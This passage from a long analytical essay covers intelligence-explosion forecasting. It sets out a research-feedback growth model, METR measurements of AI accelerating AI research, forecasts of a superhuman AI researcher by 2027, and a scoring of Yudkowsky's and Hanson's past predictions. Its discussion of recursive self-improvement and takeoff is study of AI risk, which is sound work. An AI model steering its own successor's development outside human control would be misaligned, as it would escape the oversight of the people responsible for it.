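Economists who study research already had a suitable equation. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much ability it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research labor. The proportional growth rate of *A* is

*L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*b*</sup>.

The exponent *a* measures how much extra labor helps. It is usually below 1, because people in a larger workforce duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. If the workforce stays the same size, progress slows.

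Now suppose that AIs do the research, so that doubling the level of the software also doubles the labor. With *L* proportional to *A*, the growth rate becomes

*A*<sup>*a*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*b*</sup> = *A*<sup>*a* − *b*</sup>.

Growth accelerates if *a* is greater than *b*, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if *a* is smaller. This is Yudkowsky's 2008 feedback equation with *p* equal to 1 + *a* − *b*, but researchers can estimate these exponents from past data. If a human workforce keeps doubling at a regular rate, software in the long run doubles *a*/*b* times for every doubling of labor.

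With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, the growth rate is *A*<sup>0.1</sup>, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.75, it is *A*<sup>−0.15</sup>, and each doubling takes about 11% longer. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the times are:

| Doubling | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
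| Second | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| Fifth | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth | 6.4 months | 30.6 months |
| All ten together | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

Mathematically, the accelerating case reaches infinity after about 15 years, though some physical limit would stop it earlier. It is still not a hard takeoff, since the software takes seven and a half years to become a thousand times better. The starting speed matters as much as the exponents. If a large workforce of AIs cut the first doubling to one month, the same thousandfold gain would take under eight months in the accelerating case and under seventeen even in the slowing one.

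### Estimates of the ratio

The ratio *a*/*b* is 1.2 in the accelerating case and 0.8 in the slowing one, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI trends, estimated it for several kinds of software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of the work put into it. Estimates for some other kinds of software, such as computer vision, were above 1 but very uncertain.

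In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025), of the research organization Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. Because the range is so wide, the forecast mostly reflects uncertainty about the exponents.

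### A loop made of laboratories

Yudkowsky's seed AI was a single program that would read and rewrite its own code. In the loop that exists in 2026, AI systems at companies write training code, run experiments and help produce training data. People choose what to pursue, and the company then trains a successor on a very large number of chips, leaving the model that did the work unchanged.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which an AI can design and develop its successor without human help, and says "We are not there yet". It also describes how the company has moved closer to that point. In 2023, Anthropic's staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots. Later models edited whole files, and current ones run code themselves and hand hours of work to other AIs.

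This arrangement is slower than the one Yudkowsky imagined, because a large gain usually has to wait for the next training run. A company can improve the software tools around a model and use them the same day, but that leaves the model unchanged. The loop also depends on chips, electricity and data from outside the laboratory, much as Hanson's UberTool depended on its suppliers, so people can interrupt it at many points. In one way it is easier to run than a seed AI, because neither the engineers nor the model needs to understand how the model thinks in order to train a better one.

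In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) notes that AI assistance speeds up the research but does not directly supply more chips or data. Linch compares this to Los Alamos, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb, because the factories that made the uranium and plutonium would have taken just as long.

### Whether computing power stops the loop

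AI researchers test ideas by training trial models, which requires chips. Suppose labor and chips matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product (economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function). Ten times the labor on the same chips then produces only about 3.2 times the output.

This changes the accelerating case. Past estimates of *a* come from years in which labor and chips grew together, so they include the effect of both. If half of the 0.6 comes from chips, then a loop that adds labor but no chips has an *a* of 0.3. That is below the *b* of 0.5, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

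People who expect the loop to continue reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many trials each time software efficiency doubles, *a* goes back up to 0.6. Skeptics answer that small trials often mislead, and that the informative ones have to be nearly as large as the leading models. Because those models keep growing, skeptics argue, more efficient training doesn't increase the number of informative trials researchers can run.

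Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor could easily replace chips. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, the two became strong complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. With data from only four companies, they could not determine which version was right.

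If labor and chips are strong enough complements, there is a ceiling on how much adding labor alone can raise output. Suppose output is 1/(0.5/*L* + 0.5/*C*), where *L* is labor, *C* is the number of chips, and both start at 1. If the number of chips stays fixed, ten times the labor raises output 1.8 times, and even unlimited labor can only double it. Measurements of how much AI has already sped up research can therefore test how low this ceiling is.

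### What time horizons measure

The best-known measurements of AI ability come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to find the AI's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the tasks take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes them sooner.

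Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

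The models did much worse where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful tests is part of AI research, so the models' failure at it is direct evidence that some of the work still needs people.

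The growth rate holds up well under reanalysis. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a consistent error as large as the differences between individual testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that longer tasks are steadily harder for AI, except that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models had passed the 30-minute mark by March 2025, so the easier stretch can't explain their later progress.

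A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and need no knowledge of earlier decisions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the projection, since Naam estimated the horizons from other test scores. Even so, *L* in the growth model stands for real research work, and a long time horizon on tidy tasks overstates how much of that work an AI can do.

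### How much faster is research going?

In August 2025, METR began an experiment to measure how much AI helps developers by letting them use it on some tasks and not on others. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They were probably the ones AI helped most, so the remaining data understated its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered.

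Output is easier to count. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In July 2026, METR (2026) calculated that if programming used to take half of a researcher's time and productivity follows a Cobb–Douglas function, eight times the code makes the researcher 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times as productive. Other standard functions also gave more than 2. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful as before, but AI-written code may well be wordier.

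Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study of Anthropic that METR conducted from August to October 2026. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks working with internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They tracked Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and estimated that since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

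Other analyses of the same index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure for models from all developers together was 1.4, so Anthropic may be unusual, or its earlier scores may have been too low. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

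Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling the work of researchers. She measured progress in effective compute, which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as the increase in computing power that would have produced the same gain without better algorithms. For example, training a model on twice the computing power, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, is a fourfold increase in effective compute.

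If chips and algorithms each used to supply half of this growth, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allowed for a factor between 2 and 3. She assumed that labor and experiments matter equally, so labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raised her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

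These numbers are consistent, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because Cotra's assumptions allow a wide range and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. If she is right that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, computing power does not yet limit research as tightly as it does in the formula with a ceiling of 2. A looser limit could still take effect later.

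OpenAI's data also show a break in the trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) looks at 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same hidden sample of the company's own code. Their log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. AI's help with research, larger training runs and a better choice of training data could all have contributed, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each did.

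Epoch AI likewise found that progress had sped up on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics. AI is easy to train in these fields because computers can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

Even a doubled rate of progress at Anthropic doesn't prove that *a* is greater than *b*. Progress speeds up when AIs join the workforce whatever the exponents are, and one year of faster progress is too short to show whether the growth rate will keep rising afterwards.

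### Forecasts after METR's study

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within a week of METR's study. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had moved their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had also stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knew how long a horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers. They preferred to project how much AI speeds up programming.

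By November the group thought its model had been badly wrong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures as showing that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly that figure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

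They mainly forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company with this system would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They estimated its arrival in several ways:

| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
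| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of model ability | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The full model gives later dates if its runs also have to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. All the forecasters now expect the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

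The dates in the table agree partly because the methods share evidence. Most depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, and Anthropic may not be typical. Two methods also depend on AI getting better at choosing experiments, which is close to the kind of judgment METR found weak. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion. They could not say with confidence why their earlier model had failed, which is a reason for wide error bars in both directions.

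Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down. They urged companies to slow down, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they do not think any company is on track to make a superhuman researcher safe.

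## 1999 to 2026: how forecasters have judged the predictions

The forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are answering a question that Yudkowsky began giving dates for in 1999. The table marks his "current rate, no Singularity" dates from *The Plan to Singularity* as conditional. It also includes a forecast from 2001 and the target date for his own project, which he said was not the most likely date.

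| Prediction | Date | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 | Conditional | Has not arrived |
| Adults re-engineered for better reasoning | 2015 | Conditional | Has not happened |
| AI | 2020 | Conditional | Late; no AI yet improves itself without people |
| Headbands that join brain and computer to amplify thought | 2020 | Conditional | Has not happened |
| People enhanced in childhood start to contribute | 2030 | Conditional | Not yet due, but very unlikely |
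| Uploading | 2040 | Conditional | Not yet due |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 | Conditional | Not yet due |
| His project completes a seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | Missed |
| His institute's AI becomes smarter than humans | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Forecast | Failed |

Nanotechnology is the clearest failure among Yudkowsky's conditional dates, because he gave a range as well as a date. He first put a 95% chance on its arriving between 2002 and 2020, and even odds on its arriving by 2012. He later moved the middle of the range to 2010 or earlier. The machines he had in mind still don't exist, so the range was wrong and his revision went in the wrong direction.

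The other conditional dates are harder to score. If a technology is late, the pace of work may have slowed, and then the date no longer applies. The dates from 2030 onward are harder still, because AI is already good enough to help with brain research, which arguably breaks the condition that nothing else on the list comes first.

Yudkowsky still predicted the timing of augmentation poorly. Anyone enhanced in childhood would have to be a teenager by now to contribute to research by 2030, and nobody performed such enhancements in time. The first baby selected with a polygenic score will turn ten in 2030. He also expected re-engineered adults five years before AI, but AI came first.

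Whether the AI date was a near miss depends on what counts as AI. Systems that can converse, write code and answer questions on almost any subject came into wide use within three years of 2020. But in the *Plan* Yudkowsky equated AI with "the full Singularity", which has still not happened six years after the predicted date.

### Garfinkel's case against deference

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI, and that people should aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant doing whatever would improve the odds. Many readers took the post very seriously, although it contained few new arguments. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, suspected that they were deferring to Yudkowsky, that is, adopting his estimate because it was his. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, gave six reasons for caution:

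- Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default.
- He had expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI, probably by about 2010.
- In the 2008 debate with Hanson he was confident that a small team with little computing power could set off an intelligence explosion.
- By the early 2010s he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps.
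- He later relied on theorems about consistent choice to argue that advanced AI would be dangerous, and Garfinkel thought the theorems implied little about real systems.
- He had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel considered only the nanotechnology and small-team predictions clear failures. He called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would surely look better. He also gave about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post.

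Garfinkel concluded that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments and take the danger seriously, but give his estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

A critic who picks out someone's bad predictions can refute the claim that the person has an exceptionally good record, but can't show that the record is worse than other people's, because nobody knows how many predictions the critic passed over.

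One of the examples is also weaker than it looks. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky, when Hanson pressed him, had allowed that economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. But in the full quotation, which is in a footnote, Yudkowsky said that this figure didn't sound right except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology, and that bringing an AI to the critical point might take years. Garfinkel reasonably answered that the prediction would remain extreme even at ten orders of magnitude.

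### What the replies established

Several readers thought it unreasonable to judge Yudkowsky in his forties by what he wrote at 20. One compared it to digging up old school essays, and noted that the 2001 forecast came with the words "only a guess". Yudkowsky had also disowned his work from those years. Another reader objected that disowned predictions still count, because otherwise anyone could have a perfect record by disowning their mistakes.

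A disavowal is still relevant if it shows that the person has learned from the mistake. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, pointed to a 20,000-word series of essays in which Yudkowsky examined his early errors. The series includes *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky 2008), and in the comments on that essay he confirmed that his younger self had valued intelligence for its own sake. This helps to explain why he once trusted any superintelligence to be good, but not why he expected nanotechnology by 2010. Garfinkel likewise observed that Yudkowsky wrote much more in the essays about how he came to worry about AI than about how he came to be wrong about dates.

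However, Garfinkel had missed some of what Yudkowsky wrote. Yudkowsky briefly admitted these errors in a later public essay, where he made fun of "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had expected AI in 2020 and a war with nanotechnology before 2015.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but rated him among the best few thinkers in the world on the subject. Ngo argued that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", because people who never make large claims never get any wrong. In his view, such thinkers are most useful for showing which ideas deserve attention, and their exact probabilities matter less.

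Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually original, but said this doesn't make his probabilities reliable. He imagined someone who in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would raise their own estimates, though to nowhere near 50%. Their estimates would then be closer to that person's, but the 50% might still have been overconfident.

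Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave the example of a donor who wants to prevent pandemics that could end humanity, a decision that depends on the exact figure. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, this work matters in one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them, so the same donation is worth 5,000 times as much. Others doubted that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was so high and guessed about 95%, but the donation would still be worth ten times as much at 50% as at 95%. Yudkowsky's originality therefore makes him worth reading but doesn't justify basing funding decisions on his numbers.

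One reader defended Yudkowsky's 1999 date for AI as one of his best predictions. The reader guessed that Yudkowsky had implicitly given AI about a 15% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2030, and that the more thoughtful skeptics would have given it 1%. By these estimates, if AI of the relevant kind arrives in those years, Yudkowsky will have given that outcome 15 times the probability the skeptics did.

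On nanotechnology, the same test favors a skeptic over Yudkowsky. A skeptic who gave it a 5% chance of arriving by 2020 gave a 95% chance that it would not. Yudkowsky's range implied at most a 5% chance that it would not, so the skeptic scores better by a factor of at least 19. The two results roughly cancel out, although the figures for AI are guesses because the 2020 date for AI had no range.

Another reader argued that Yudkowsky's failed prediction of extinction shouldn't count at all, because anyone alive to check such a prediction will find that it failed. This is a reasonable point about extinction, but it doesn't excuse the date he predicted. Yudkowsky thought some people might survive the arrival of nanotechnology, so there could have been witnesses. And 27 years later engineers still can't build the machines, which shows that he misjudged how close they were.

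After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim. He had hardly tried to weigh Yudkowsky's bad predictions against his years of thought and original ideas, which he would have needed to do to say how much weight Yudkowsky deserves. He also said he had used the first examples that came to mind. He meant them to show a dramatic and overconfident belief behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but a reader noted that both clear failures came from the same early stage. Garfinkel still believed the record showed a bias toward dramatic predictions. He thought the nanotechnology example was especially relevant because Yudkowsky now says something very similar about AI.

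### Yudkowsky against Hanson, question by question

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor tried a fairer method, scoring Yudkowsky and Hanson against each other using only the book of their debate, which also contains material from as late as 2013. Using one document made it harder to pick favorable examples. The contributor considered only the questions on which later AI had provided strong evidence, and asked whose followers would have been less surprised by it.

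| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or uploading? | AI | Uploading, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI carry over to others? | Not easily | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and knowledge | Hanson |
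| Does AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Not much of it | A great deal | Unclear |
| Will AI come from a few deep insights? | Yes, perhaps ten | No, from many small improvements | Unclear |

The contributor put Hanson slightly ahead overall. The result could range from a tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how much each question counts.

Hanson did best on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps a 1996 one. But AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program usually credited with starting the present era of AI, depended on graphics chips that let its makers train a much larger neural network. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

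Some readers replied that researchers in 2008 would have made much progress on the hardware they had if they had known today's algorithms. Yudkowsky has similarly blamed the enormous use of computing power on researchers' limitations. They may be right, but nobody has found the algorithm that would prove it, and a forecast has to account for researchers' actual abilities.

It is less clear who was right about sharing. In Hanson's favor, nearly all developers now use similar neural networks, and engineers can connect a language model to an image model or merge two closely related models by averaging their internal numbers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sided with Yudkowsky on this question because developers mostly train each new system from scratch. Merging also works only for models that share a starting point, so two companies can't combine their models this way. Methods do spread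 easily, because people publish them, copy them or take them to new jobs. Hanson was therefore right that gains would spread, but little of that spread has come from AIs trading what they have learned.

Hanson's worst prediction was about Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. He expected AIs able to use Cyc to arrive well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing and never needed Cyc. Zack Davis quoted this prediction in the comments on an earlier critique, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, by the blogger Jotto999 (2022). Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He was right that an AI needs a huge stock of knowledge, but badly wrong about how it would get one. One reader therefore thought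 the comparison credited him with the success of systems that his own theory had ruled out.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI depends on human knowledge. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero became the world's best Go player without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this in his favor. Hanson thought it proved little, since he had always allowed for fast progress on narrow tasks. Language models, which are far more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written. Christiano sided with Hanson on this question, partly because the leading systems of 2023 mostly imitated people and discovered little. Leading systems now do discover things, including new mathematics, but they still begin by learning from human writing.

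In the comments on Jotto999's post, Christiano had already divided the credit differently. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how soon AI would matter and on whether one general method would serve many purposes. Hanson had estimated the pace by asking specialists how far their fields had moved toward human ability. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, reported 5% in twenty years for reasoning by analogy, which at a constant rate means 400 years for the whole distance. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten of the letter puzzles used in that field, and it got nine right.

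Christiano sided with Hanson on the size of AI projects. Yudkowsky had imagined a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement", but by 2022 the leading projects cost billions of dollars. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had perhaps 30 employees when it released its language model GPT-2 and 60 at the time of GPT-3, so a team of ten might still catch up. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and Habryka agreed that this was evidence against his view.

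### Why the record is so hard to score

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson wrote most of his claims in a form that anyone could check. Yudkowsky later said he had argued for simple architectures that work across many subjects, and had pointed out to Hanson that the brain has no special region for designing cars. The LessWrong contributor searched the book for the car example and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky had said that a human-level AI could learn many jobs, but not that its design would be simple.

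Judging a claim years later also leaves too much room for interpretation. If two careful readers can decide the same question in favor of opposite sides, the claims were too vague to settle the matter. Davis pointed out that finding reasons why one's own view was "less surprised" by events is hardly more difficult than defending the view itself. This applies both to Yudkowsky's supporters and to the 2023 comparison.

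Gato, a 2022 system from DeepMind, could write text, describe pictures and play video games with a single neural network. After it appeared, users of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, moved their expected date for a general AI system sharply earlier. One forecaster, who had expected such a system in 2034 when the community expected it in 2042, moved to 2026. Yudkowsky mocked the community for being surprised. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, agreed with him because Gato only combined methods that researchers had already published. But Yudkowsky hadn't entered a date of his own on Metaculus, so nobody can tell how much better he would have done. He has said that he avoids naming years because he expects the numbers to be worse than his intuitions.

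Yudkowsky did give a probability on one question with a deadline. In discussions that Christiano wrote up in February 2022, the two estimated the chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given the outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, but this is only a small success because he too thought it would probably not happen.

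### Forecasts of augmentation and of the explosion itself

None of Garfinkel's six examples concerns augmentation, and the 2023 comparison addresses it only in discussing uploading. The dates in the *Plan* test Yudkowsky's judgment about augmentation more strictly than either critique does. Shulman and Bostrom's fifty-year forecast for embryo selection runs until 2064, and nothing so far contradicts it.

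In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked more directly about the explosion argument in a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at every task within two years of reaching human level. Respondents also judged the argument that a feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research, would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought this argument was likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it roughly even odds, and half thought it unlikely.

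In the same survey, the experts' combined forecast in 2016 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. If present forecasts for the late 2020s are roughly right, that date was about thirty years too late, while Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction was less than ten years too early.

### What 2025 and 2026 change

Recent progress in AI has made some of Yudkowsky's predictions look better. In 2023 he had only a small advantage over Hanson on whether AI or uploading would come first, because both had been very unsure about dates. That advantage should now be larger, since AI does skilled work in many fields and nobody is close to uploading a person. Hanson's slow timeline also looks much worse than it did.

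Yudkowsky's emphasis on feedback also looks better. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Yudkowsky said forecasters would miss this kind of effect if they extended old trends. But the feedback loop depends on large companies and expensive training runs, as Hanson's view of computing power would suggest.

It is still unclear whether one project will pull far ahead of the rest, the question that mattered most to Yudkowsky and Hanson. Progress sped up more at Anthropic than across all developers. Yudkowsky could cite that gap and Hanson could cite the speedup across the whole field, but one year of data is too little to show who is right.

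Yudkowsky's prediction of a takeoff within weeks or hours has not been fully tested either. AI systems have now spent several years within the human range, better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. This counts against the version in which an AI goes from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein almost at once, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, when an AI can do all the research by itself.

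Garfinkel's advice about deference still holds after these changes, though his second example now looks less damning. In 2001 Yudkowsky was wrong about who would build advanced AI and how, but not absurdly wrong about when. Being roughly right about when AI would arrive is little evidence about whether it will kill everyone, and it was Yudkowsky's estimate of that risk that Garfinkel told people not to copy. The closest precedent for that estimate in Yudkowsky's record is still his prediction about nanotechnology.

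## 2009 to 2026: augmentation as an alternative to superintelligent AI

Yudkowsky's fear of AI eventually led him back to augmentation. In 1996 he wanted smarter people because they could bring about the Singularity sooner. Since 2023 he has wanted them to solve AI alignment, the problem of building an AI whose goals are good for people. His plan assumes that governments first stop companies from building more powerful AI.

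### The debate in 2009 and 2013

Yudkowsky rejected the idea of leaving AI safety to augmented humans in 2006, but others on LessWrong kept discussing it. In 2009 a contributor proposed making as many people as possible smarter to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. One supporter guessed that if everyone became 1% smarter, nobody would notice much in daily life, but the economy might grow by a few percent and governments might work better. Most of that benefit would go to society as a whole, so each person might prefer to let others take a drug that raises intelligence and risk its side effects.

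One reader objected that the most likely catastrophes, such as accidents with AI or biotechnology, would come from fairly intelligent people who mean well, and that enhancement would create more such people. Others expected smarter people to get better at defending whatever they already believed. The contributor offered little evidence, citing research showing that intelligent people avoid some but by no means all common errors of reasoning, and a correlation between test scores and the quality of government. A reader pointed out that the scores came from children in American public schools, so good government may have raised the scores by providing better schools.

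Supporters also used the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had devised to detect a bias toward keeping things as they are. Anyone who thinks that more intelligence would be harmful has to say whether less would be better. If they think less would also be worse, they are claiming that the present level happens to be the best one, and they should explain why. One reader suggested that societies adapt to people as they are, so a sudden change can do harm until societies readjust, as would happen if everyone became completely truthful overnight. This is a good reason to enhance people slowly, but it doesn't show that the present level is best in the long run.

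Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, was doubtful about augmentation in 2013. He thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out how to build a friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, provided nobody built an unfriendly one first. If they failed, he expected it to be for lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that these keep improving with IQ above about 140. Shulman had suggested to him that augmentation might make AI development depend more on understanding and less on hardware. Muehlhauser agreed but thought the effect was too small to change the outcome.

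Safety researchers would gain a lead if they could keep the technology to themselves. Muehlhauser thought this would be very hard unless the technology had a drawback, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that only the most devoted would accept. He gave more weight to how widespread augmentation would speed up all research, including research on dangerous AI, and he leaned toward thinking that a world with slower growth had a better chance. He noted that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI disagreed with some of his views.

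A reader replied that whether a team can solve the problem matters less than how often a team is right when it thinks it has solved it. Yudkowsky now bases his case for augmentation largely on this point.

### "Back off and augment"

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down all large AI training runs. In an interview the next day, he said that nobody would solve alignment within a few years and that a sane planet would stop AI and work on making people smarter. He would have exempted AI trained only on biology, with no text from the internet. He did not expect any of this to happen and said he thought "we are all going to die."

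Yudkowsky called human enhancement a "Hail Mary pass", after the desperate long throw at the end of a football game. He also suggested putting people in brain scanners and flashing a light whenever they rationalized, so that they could learn to stop. This was almost the same as the indicator light he wanted in 1996 and the scanner training he proposed in 1999. He also mentioned uploading people and upgrading the copies or running them faster. He doubted that genetically engineered humans would be ready in time.

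In a comment on LessWrong, Yudkowsky summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". One reader called this a worse version of OpenAI's plan to have AIs do alignment research. Another replied that augmentation starts with well-meaning people and faces the biological problem of raising their intelligence, whereas OpenAI has to give intelligent machines good intentions.

Faggella interviewed Yudkowsky about the proposal in the podcast *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. Yudkowsky and Soares then explained it more fully in *Why would making humans smarter help*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable, but that a researcher's belief in a solution is currently poor evidence that it works. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could in principle have told real knowledge of how to make gold from the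 illusion of it, but in practice kept fooling themselves. People in most sciences survive such mistakes and learn from them, but the first serious mistake with a superintelligence could kill everyone.

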